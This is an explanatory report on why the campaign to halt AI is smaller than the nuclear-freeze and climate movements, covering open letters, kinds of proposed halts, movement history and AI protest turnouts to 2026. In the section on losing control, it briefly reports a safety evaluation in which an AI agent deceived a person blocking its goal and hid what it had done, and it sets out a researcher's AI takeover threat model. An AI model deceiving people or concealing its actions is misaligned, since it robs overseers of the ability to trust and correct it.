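# Why the Campaign to Halt AI Is Small Compared with the Nuclear and Climate Campaigns

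## What do campaigners want to halt, and what is being compared?

The campaign to halt AI is a loose collection of advocacy groups, open letters, petitions and protests whose supporters want companies or governments to stop developing more capable artificial intelligence, either temporarily or permanently. This demand became prominent in March 2023. Many supporters look to older causes as models, above all the campaigns against nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, but their own campaign is small compared with either. In June 1982, an estimated million people marched to New York's Central Park to demand a nuclear freeze (Lovely, 2026, *Freeze AI!*), and no AI protest has come near that size.

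### Frontier AI and the fear of losing control

Campaigners want to halt frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract and work through a proof, whereas a narrow system does a single job, such as reading medical scans. Only a few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their engineers first train a model to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then reward it for outputs that score well. Both stages use a lot of compute, the processing power of specialised chips.

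Some of the people who developed these methods now fear them. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, hosted the second annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. They were given by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told the audience he had assumed throughout his career that machines more intelligent than people would be a good thing. He now thinks that superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it.

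Their argument starts from the premise that a system can be intelligent without wanting what people want. Training rewards high scores, so a model that gives answers people rate well may still be pursuing something its trainers never intended. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude deceived a person who stood in the way of its goal and hid what it had done. People can catch such behaviour while they understand the work better than the machine does. Hinton worries about what happens once they no longer do, when supervising the machine would be like a five-year-old minding a very tough adult.

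Christiano fears an AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems pursuing goals would then "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have as much chance as a private citizen against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the odds of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip", and he hopes governments will slow development enough to lower those odds. On a podcast the following week, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

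These are personal judgements, and many people reject them. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) reports that the campaign's detractors describe the fear as paranoia that adds to the hype around AI. But Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, so his alarm is hard to attribute to ignorance of the technology.

### Three public statements, 2023 to 2025

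The demand for a halt reached a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023. The institute is a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before, for six months or longer. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and said that if the laboratories did not act quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

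Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within days, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later reached 31,810. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges that people maliciously added some false names before the official release.

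The six months passed without a pause, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in 2025. But around the time of the letter, Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, began gathering people online who wanted an international pause. His group grew into PauseAI, a volunteer movement with chapters in several countries.

On 30 May 2023 a second non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published its single-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, according to which preventing human extinction by AI should be a worldwide priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's founders, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not. Two other signatories came from the older causes: Bill McKibben, the climate campaigner, and Angela Kane,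 a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

The sentence contains no demand, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run without contradiction. That helps explain why so many distinguished people signed it. Governments did act in the following year. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points to President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and to safety testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It credits them largely to an inside strategy, in which advocates worked from jobs in government, think tanks and the companies. Neither measure halted anything, and President Trump later rescinded the order.

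The third statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, again made a demand. Launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), it called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

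The signers were a more unusual mix than before. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio beside the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. No head of a frontier AI company appears among the notable names. One count found 71,390 signatures and a later one found 134,015, more than four times the total for the pause letter. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans agreed that developers should not build superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, instead announced that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who backed the unregulated status quo, and the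 64% is the sounder figure.

Since then some of the pressure has come from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The signers wanted the option of slowing down in case they need it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

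### Pause, freeze, ban and regulation

People who want AI "stopped" can mean quite different things, and the differences affect who counts as part of the campaign.

A pause is a temporary halt, and the one proposed in 2023 was narrow. The Future of Life Institute explained that it would not affect most AI research or any product already on the market, only the few developers able to train something larger than GPT-4. PauseAI (2024) wants a pause with no fixed end, "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". Its proposal covers any model with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), any training run of more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and any system likely to exceed GPT-4. Frontier models passed GPT-4 long ago, so the same wording today would stop nearly every leading developer from training a successor until it could guarantee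 safety. PauseAI also accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train such systems and the pause would become a ban.

Other pauses are conditional or partial. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a treaty that would take effect only once government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Christiano's own proposal is even narrower: developers should stop improving their training algorithms now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. He thinks fixing it would take months, possibly six to twelve. He conceded that few people share his view.

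A freeze would hold AI capabilities at their present level. The word comes from the nuclear campaign, whose founding text of 1980 proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union agree to a "ban on all further testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons". In autumn 2026 the advocacy group Irreplaceable adopted the word in its slogan "Freeze AI Now" and called a *National Walkout to Freeze AI* for 20 October. Partners in the walkout include the climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

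A freeze on AI is harder to write into law than to call for. The draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would limit computing power worldwide and open negotiations on an agency to enforce the limit. Compute is useful to cap because, as the Future of Life Institute observed, most researchers consider the amount used in a training run a good proxy for the resulting model's power. The proxy becomes less accurate over time, however, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. A fixed cap would therefore slow progress without quite freezing it, so PauseAI also suggests restricting the publication of new training methods. Some critics cited by Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, object that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up.

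A ban outlaws a kind of system, and the best-known proposal for one is the 2025 statement. Its supporters disagree about whether to call it a ban. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The definition of superintelligence also varies. In the note that accompanies the statement, superintelligence would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while in the press release it need only outperform them at "most cognitive tasks". A loose definition is workable in a petition, but a regulator would need a more precise one to decide whether a particular model is legal.

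Ordinary regulation lets development continue under rules. The pause letter itself listed such rules, including "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI", independent audits and liability for harm. Much current activism seeks only such rules. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported that in October 2026 the group Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. Others ask for both regulation and a halt to some development. Resistbot's petition *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It's Too Late* urges Congress to require "mandatory independent safety evaluations for frontier AI systems" and to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade themselves without human approval, until independently verified standards exist. A person who wants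 only the evaluations is worried about AI but is not campaigning for a halt. Counts that include such people make the campaign look much larger than it is.

### What the comparison measures

The AI, nuclear and climate campaigns can be compared by their people, money and institutions. People means those who march, volunteer or join. Signatures are weaker evidence, since signing takes a minute and costs nothing. The most relevant money is what goes to campaigning for a halt, which has to be counted separately from the much larger sums for AI safety research. Institutions are what remains after a protest, from membership organisations to treaties and inspection agencies. PauseAI wants an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, so the nuclear side already has a kind of institution that AI campaigners are still asking for. Crowd estimates also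 miss researchers who take jobs at frontier companies to make their models safer, though they may fear AI as much as any marcher does.

The three causes differ in what they oppose. Nuclear campaigners opposed weapons that states held. Ordinary people did not use warheads, so they gave up no convenience by demanding fewer of them, and two governments could have carried out the freeze on their own. Climate campaigners oppose a by-product of ordinary life. Almost everyone emits carbon, so almost everyone has to change something to cut emissions. But nobody wants the carbon itself, and a household that changes its source of power keeps its heat and light.

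AI campaigners oppose research on a product that more than a billion people use. The capability they fear is the same one customers pay for, so they cannot offer a substitute as climate campaigners can with clean energy. Their position is made easier by the fact that most proposals for a halt would leave today's chatbots running and forbid only stronger successors. The public would lose only future improvements, perhaps including medical advances. But the danger is also in the future, whereas nuclear campaigners could point to Hiroshima. Some of the gap in size may therefore be due to differences in what the three campaigns oppose, more than to any failing of the campaigners.

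A social movement is many people and groups acting together over time to win or prevent a change. Three scholarly ideas about why some movements grow are useful here.

- **Resources:** movements grow when they can draw on money, staff and existing organisations. Henry Maar, a historian of the nuclear freeze, concluded that religious groups were its most significant backers, as Lovely notes.
- **Political opportunity:** movements grow when events in government give people a reason to act or a chance of success. President Reagan's militarism brought mainstream Democrats and retired admirals into the freeze coalition alongside radical pacifists.
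- **Framing:** movements grow when they describe a problem and its remedy in terms that outsiders readily take up. Randall Forsberg, the defence analyst who wrote the 1980 freeze proposal, thought the public avoided campaigns against single weapons because the arguments were too technical, and she offered one plain demand in their place.

A clear demand may not be a sensible one. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". In December 2026, *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) revived this criticism against the campaigners who now take the freeze as their model.

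## How did the nuclear and climate campaigns grow large?

The nuclear freeze campaign, which some AI campaigners now take as their model, came late in the history of protest against nuclear weapons. Physicists foresaw an arms race before the first bomb exploded in 1945, but the march to Central Park took place 37 years later, in 1982. The movement grew, collapsed and grew again between those dates. Mass protests over climate change took even longer to follow scientists' warnings.

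### Warnings without a crowd, 1943 to 1954

The earliest warnings came from scientists close to the bomb project. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from Nazi-occupied Denmark in 1943 and then visited the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. He focused at once on the arms race that would follow when the Soviet Union also had the bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), and he warned President Roosevelt of this danger in a July 1944 memorandum. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists, mostly in Chicago, made a similar case in the Franck Report, named after the chemist James Franck. The report argued that using the bomb on Japan would shock world opinion, start an arms race and spoil the chance of international control.

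According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *Nuclear Protest Movements*, scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in the autumn of 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, and soon renamed it the Federation of American Scientists. It had some 3,000 members at its height and worked alongside pacifists and advocates of world government.

These scientists had expertise, fame and two destroyed cities to point to, but most of the public disagreed with them. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) cite a poll in which more than 80% of Americans approved of dropping the bomb on Japan, and almost as many welcomed its development. The Cold War then made disarmament look like a Soviet cause. Communists ran a rival petition that purportedly drew 2.5 million American signatures, and the independent groups suffered from being confused with the Communists. President Truman's loyalty order of 1947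 made scientists who worked for the federal government afraid of being labeled Communist, according to the NYC Nuclear Archive, a history site at Pace University. By the early 1950s the scientists' movement had lost most of its influence.

### Fallout brings in the public

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The yield was 15 megatons, although planners had expected 6. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands, where the authorities evacuated 236 residents. It also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, 14 miles outside the official danger area. The US government had hoped to control what the public learned, but the boat returned to port two weeks later with its crew ill.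 One of them died that September of a liver condition that the radiation may have aggravated.

The Bravo test gave more people a reason to be afraid. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, that people now realised contamination could reach them through their food, water and air. In May 1954 housewives in the Suginami ward of Tokyo started a petition against hydrogen bombs. By 1955 it had 32 million signatures, about a third of the Japanese population, according to *How Japan Learned About…*. So a campaign does not always need decades to become enormous, though Japan was a special case as the only country to have suffered nuclear attack. In Britain a petition that began in April 1954 collected a million names, according to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND)'s own history.

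Americans organised more slowly. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959 (Boyer 1984, *From Activism to Apathy*). In 1957 the humanitarian Albert Schweitzer spoke out against the bomb, a congressional committee held hearings on fallout, and 2,000 scientists petitioned for an end to testing. That year the magazine editor Norman Cousins and others formed the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. They announced it with a large advertisement in the *New York Times*, and it grew to some 25,000 members. A later SANE advertisement showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried."

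CND held its first public meeting in London in February 1958, and at Easter marchers set out for the nuclear weapons establishment at Aldermaston, 52 miles away. The organisers had expected perhaps 300 people. CND says around 4,000 started the march and 8,000 took part on the final day. Plonka puts attendance at later marches at 50,000 to 150,000.

By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to keep a moratorium on nuclear testing, and 64% named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. The movement kept growing through independent groups even while its leading organisation, SANE, was splitting. In 1960, after a senator accused SANE of Communist infiltration, it barred Communists from membership, and several directors and the entire student branch left in protest. Women Strike for Peace, an independent group that started in 1961, soon brought out 50,000 women in sixty cities.

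### Why the crowds went home after 1963

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the antinuclear movement quickly collapsed. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 came in spring 1964. By 1965 the share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem had dropped from 64% to 16%. Yet the United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, and both superpowers kept building missiles.

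Boyer asked why people stopped protesting while nuclear weapons multiplied. He considered two popular answers: that the prospect of annihilation numbs the mind, and that the Pentagon and its contractors shape public opinion. He thought both might be true, but both influences had been present throughout, so neither could explain why the movement rose, fell and rose again. The same test applies to explanations of the AI campaign, because a permanent feature of human psychology cannot by itself explain why protest changes from one decade to the next.

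His own explanation combined several changes. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and testing disappeared from the news when it went underground. Officials promoted nuclear power as a benefit to mankind. Nuclear strategy became a specialty that outsiders could barely follow, and its theory of deterrence held that the weapons existed so that nobody would use them. Most important, the Vietnam War took over the attention of the activists themselves. In a 1969 Gallup poll, 63% of respondents listed Vietnam among the country's main problems and 2% listed nuclear war. SANE removed the word "Nuclear" from its name the same year.

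Boyer acknowledged that some of the relief was reasonable, because relations between the superpowers had improved and war seemed less likely. People had been responding much more to the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons than to the number of weapons.

### Randall Forsberg's proposal

The chance of nuclear war seemed to rise again in the late 1970s. In *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, Evangelista (2026) dates the turning point to the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency, before Ronald Reagan took office. In December 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. News then leaked of a presidential directive with plans for "limited" nuclear war. Veterans of the civil rights and Vietnam campaigns, opponents of nuclear power and survivors of the 1950s movement were available to organise a response.

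Randall Forsberg gave them a common demand. She had started as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, where she learned that earlier test ban talks had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a chapter on the freeze, reports that she reacted by asking, "Why not compromise on five?" By 1979 she was a doctoral student at MIT who often spoke to peace groups.

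Those groups already wanted a moratorium on American nuclear weapons. In a December 1979 speech described in Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that if they asked the same of the Soviet Union, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". She had earlier wanted to pair the freeze with an end to military intervention abroad, but she dropped that goal before the speech. She told Time, for its article *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that her aim had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

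The four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* followed in April 1980. It put the two arsenals at more than 50,000 weapons and warned of plans to build another 20,000. Because its demand for a halt applied to both superpowers, opponents could not easily dismiss it as surrender. It also left the existing balance in place, with reductions to come later, so neither side was asked to disarm first.

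A good demand was not enough to build a large campaign. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that Senator Mark Hatfield had proposed a freeze on deploying strategic weapons in 1979, and that President Johnson had suggested one in the 1960s. Neither proposal started a movement. Forsberg's version also attracted little attention when she first published it.

### From western Massachusetts to Central Park

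A local vote brought the nuclear freeze campaign to public attention. Randy Kehler, a peace activist who had gone to prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft, spent much of 1980 collecting signatures with other volunteers in western Massachusetts. They gathered more than 12,000, enough to put a freeze question on the November ballot in three state senate districts. The movement's national leaders thought it was too soon for a vote and feared a defeat. The freeze won 59% to 41% and carried 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Reagan won 33 communities in the area that day, and by Maar's count the freeze passed in 30 of them.

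Organisers elsewhere copied the method, which suited people who would never have gone on a march because they could bring a resolution to a town meeting or professional association they already belonged to. At their first national conference, in March 1981, freeze leaders chose to keep the agenda narrow, although some activists wanted to attack militarism in general. Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class", and it put its headquarters in St Louis instead of an East Coast city. In California, the businessman Harold Willens had organisers delete a passage about spending the savings on social needs, because polls suggested that it might lose them almost 10% of the vote. The California organisers collected more than 700,000 signatures, over twice what they needed. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze.

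Reagan administration officials also frightened the public with their remarks about nuclear war. Lovely recalls a defence official who said that the country could recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everybody would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around". Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, a review of Maar's book on the freeze, adds that Secretary of State Alexander Haig spoke of firing a nuclear weapon in Europe as a demonstration, and that the government told cities to plan for mass evacuation. In a Gallup poll of September 1981, 70% of Americans thought nuclear war a real possibility. Because the officials were in charge of the weapons, people did not need to trust an activist or a physicist to be alarmed by what they said.

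The churches brought members, meeting places and respectability. Every major American religious body outside the fundamentalist denominations supported the freeze, according to Wittner. The Catholic bishops never formally endorsed it, but like Forsberg, they called for agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons in their 1983 pastoral letter. They had come to the subject partly through their opposition to abortion. Archbishop Joseph Bernardin said in Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* that anyone who opposed abortion as the unjust taking of life could not be indifferent to nuclear warfare.

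Evangelicals disagreed about the freeze. The television preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned against it and Billy Graham spoke for it, while a Gallup poll found evangelicals in favour by more than three to one. White House staff saw religious support for the freeze as a threat. In one memo, which Maar found in the Reagan archives, they described activist clergy and churchgoers as an essential source of moral weight for the campaign.

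The march of 12 June 1982 coincided with a United Nations session on disarmament. The Michigan Daily (1982) reported crowd estimates from 500,000 to a million, the figure usually given, and the Arms Control Association's *The Fight Continues* gives a police estimate of over 750,000 by mid-afternoon. In Europe, more than a million people protested across West Germany against the new missiles on 22 October 1983, half a million of them in Bonn, according to German History in Documents and Images' *1 Million People Demonstrate against NATO's Dual-Track Decision*.

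In the autumn of 1982 freeze questions appeared on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. Voters approved them in every state except Arizona and in all but three of the localities. Wittner calls it the largest referendum on a single issue in American history, with about a third of the electorate eligible to vote on it. In one poll 72% of Americans favoured a freeze, but the Macmillan chapter reports that the proportions roughly reversed when the question included the premise that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage.

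The movement peaked there. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution, and within weeks it approved the MX, a new ten-warhead missile, by a similar margin. Forsberg said in an interview for Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987) that this vote "tore up the movement". Maar argues that politicians took up the freeze and diluted it, and that Reagan's plan for a missile shield took away its momentum. The Macmillan chapter instead blames the lack of a radical flank, which it says made the campaign easy to co-opt. Cortright thinks accounts of the collapse are exaggerated, since SANE's membership kept rising after 1984. But in June 1988, after a treaty on the European missiles had been signed, a disarmament rally in Central Park drew only about 60,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). SANE and the freeze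 campaign had merged in 1987 to form Peace Action, which still exists.

### The long wait for a climate movement

Climate campaigners inherited an environmental movement that had begun with other worries. The historian Adam Rome says in the Harvard Gazette's *How Earth Day moved environmentalism front and center* (2020) that nobody used the phrase "environmental movement" until around 1970. Before then, people campaigned separately against air pollution or the pesticide DDT, or to save a particular lake. In January 1969, an oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, killed thousands of birds, and National Geographic credits it with inspiring Senator Gaylord Nelson to try a grassroots approach.

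Nelson proposed a national teach-in for the spring of 1970, which became Earth Day. Teenagers and people in their twenties organised most of its events, of which there were at least 12,000, and by some estimates 20 million Americans took part, according to the University at Buffalo's *Earth Day in 1970*. Many of them attended a talk or discussion at school, so the figure is not directly comparable with attendance at a march. The events barely covered global warming.

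Scientists were worried about global warming long before most people outside government and science noticed it. In 1965 a panel of advisers told President Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might produce marked changes in climate by the year 2000. In 1979 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C. The public began to pay attention in June 1988, during a severe drought, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the warming was not a natural fluctuation. His testimony made front pages, and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the same year.

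No mass protest followed, and for the next two decades scientists, lawyers and lobbyists did most of the work. The Climate Institute, founded in Washington in 1986, briefed officials, and from 1989 the Climate Action Network coordinated environmental groups at international negotiations. In the United States, this strategy of working through insiders suffered its worst defeat in 2010, when a bill to cap carbon emissions failed in the Senate. The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in 2013 that the bill's backers had bargained with companies and legislators without building nationwide support that could pressure Congress.

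In 2008 the writer Bill McKibben and a group of recent students from Middlebury College in Vermont started 350.org, named after the concentration of carbon dioxide, in parts per million, that the climate scientist James Hansen considered a safe upper limit. In October 2009 the group coordinated more than 5,000 local events in a single day. In 2011 police arrested over 1,200 people at sit-ins outside the White House against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, a single project that a president could block. In September 2014 a climate march in New York drew more than 300,000 people, by the organisers' count.

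The climate campaign grew much faster after 2018. Greta Thunberg, then 15, began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament that August. In October the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that holding warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by almost half by 2030, and campaigners treated 2030 as a deadline. Extinction Rebellion launched in London the same month, and in April 2019 its members blocked roads and bridges there for more than a week, with over 1,000 arrests. Schoolchildren could join a strike without money, travel or anyone's permission, and they would still be young in 2030. Organisers claimed that as many as 7.6 million people worldwide joined the strikes of 20 to 27 September 2019.

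Climate strikers stayed home when the pandemic began in early 2020, and they have not returned in the same numbers. In New York, organisers counted about 250,000 people at the September 2019 strike and about 75,000 at a march against fossil fuels in September 2023. At the start of 2023, Extinction Rebellion announced that it would move away from public disruption. Global emissions kept rising, so relief does not explain this decline as it does the nuclear campaign's decline after 1963. A movement can evidently shrink because of interruption and fatigue even while the danger it opposes gets worse.

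### Dates compared

The intervals below depend on where one starts counting. Counting from SANE instead of the scientists' federation would shorten the nuclear campaign's time to its largest protest from 38 years to 26, and counting from 350.org would shorten the climate campaign's from 33 to 11. The climate count could also start much earlier, in 1896, when the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that burning coal would warm the planet, though he thought the effect would be pleasant. The West German crowds gathered in a few places on one day, while the climate strikers gathered in thousands of places over a week. The largest nuclear protest in a single city was the New York march of June 1982.

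| | Nuclear weapons | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Early expert warning to government | Bohr's memorandum to President Roosevelt, 1944 | Advisers' report to President Johnson, 1965 |
| First national organisation | Federation of Atomic Scientists, 1945 | Climate Institute, 1986 |
| Largest protest | West Germany, October 1983: more than 1 million across several cities | Worldwide, September 2019: up to 7.6 million (organisers) |
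| Years from warning to organisation | 1 | 21 |
| Years from organisation to largest protest | 38 | 33 |
| Years from warning to largest protest | 39 | 54 |

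## How many people campaign to halt AI?

Probably only in the low thousands of people regularly campaign to halt AI, and the largest protest reported so far drew about 1,000. Few campaign groups publish membership figures, so any estimate depends on chapter sizes, crowd counts and petitions, which vary in quality.

### The organisations

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, has spread furthest. By mid-2026 it had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It now has a small paid executive team, but PauseAI's *National Groups* describes most chapters as volunteer-run. The French chapter is an exception, with its own paid staff and more than 100 paying members.

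The most useful figures come from *One year of PauseAI UK*, a progress report by the chapter's organiser, which reports that about 20 volunteers help behind the scenes for more than three hours a month. Perhaps 100 people will fairly reliably turn up when asked. If every national group could call on as many, the total would be around 1,500, but most groups are probably smaller, since London has more PauseAI members than any other city. This estimate predates a surge of interest in September 2026. The British chapter lobbies as well as marches. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by 63 politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments.

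PauseAI US is a separate organisation under Holly Elmore, and it cooperates only informally with the others. It also wants a pause.

Stop AI, founded in California in 2024, is the campaign's radical wing. It wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

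Stop the AI Race, organised by the documentary filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, began marching in San Francisco in March 2026. The group wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". The novelist Robin Sloan wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he joined its July march because he admired that demand, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

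ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It was already campaigning in London in October 2023, on a larger scale than the billboard campaign that *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) announced for the same month. It commissions polls and briefs politicians, which is closer to lobbying than to street protest, so crowd counts don't measure most of its work.

Pull the Plug, a British group that was new in early 2026, often appears in reports of AI protests but does not demand a halt. Its *About Us* page lists a team of five and says they are not "anti-AI". The group wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who would hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI, which could include a halt.

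### Protests from 2023 to 2026

Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. They were the organiser and Joseph Miller, now the chapter's director, according to Miller's account in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). PauseAI held an international day of protest that October, but by early 2025 the British chapter had never drawn 50 people. A larger protest followed outside Google DeepMind that June.

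In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Their strikes show how much the cause matters to them, but add almost nothing to a count of supporters.

The first march to draw hundreds of people took place in London on 28 February 2026, and its size is disputed. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 people and called it the largest ever protest specifically about AI. Pull the Plug, which helped organise it, estimated 500. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". The organiser's report describes even 300 as "highly uncertain", because people came and went and nobody could see the whole crowd at once. The lower figures are more believable because they come from organisers,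 who had reason to prefer higher ones.

The marchers also wanted different things, so counting all of them as supporters of a halt probably overstates the number. PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought similar numbers, though many people supported both. The march's stated demand was that company heads publicly back a pause. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they disagreed about much but had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down".

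Stop the AI Race marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 21 March. exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) put the crowd at nearly 200, including researchers and academics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated it at "between a few dozen and a couple hundred people" and described them as mostly men and nearly all white.

Interest jumped in September 2026, after news spread of AI agents hacking companies and Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Protest crowds did not grow in proportion. On the morning of Thursday 17 September, about two dozen people attended a Stop the AI Race rally outside Dreamforce, a software conference in San Francisco, according to Torrez (2026) in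 *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

The walkout of 20 October was the widest protest so far. Irreplaceable, a coalition launched in August, organised rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. If every site had drawn two dozen, the national total would have been about 1,200. Some sites may have drawn many more people, since this count comes from one rally on a working Tuesday.

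More marches followed on 14 November, and on 21 November PauseAI held what it called its largest rally to date. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), an article on a trade site, puts attendance at around 1,000 but names neither the location nor the person who counted. This is therefore the least reliable number in the series, though it is plausible. The British organiser estimated very roughly that attendance had been doubling every seven months, and at that rate 300 people in February would have become about 700 by late November.

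Hundreds of people marched through central London on 5 December, according to *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026), a report in Socialist Worker, a party newspaper that interviewed people there. The marchers included 35 people who had come by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre. Some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", but Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* called for regulation and democratic oversight. The turnout is therefore a poor measure of how many people want a halt.

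| Date | Protest | Turnout | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, London | 2 | Miller, who was one of them, in Foot |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | 300 to 500 | The two organisers |
| 21 March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | A few dozen to nearly 200 | Transformer; exchange4media |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
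| 20 October 2026 | Walkout, outside OpenAI only | About two dozen | KQED |
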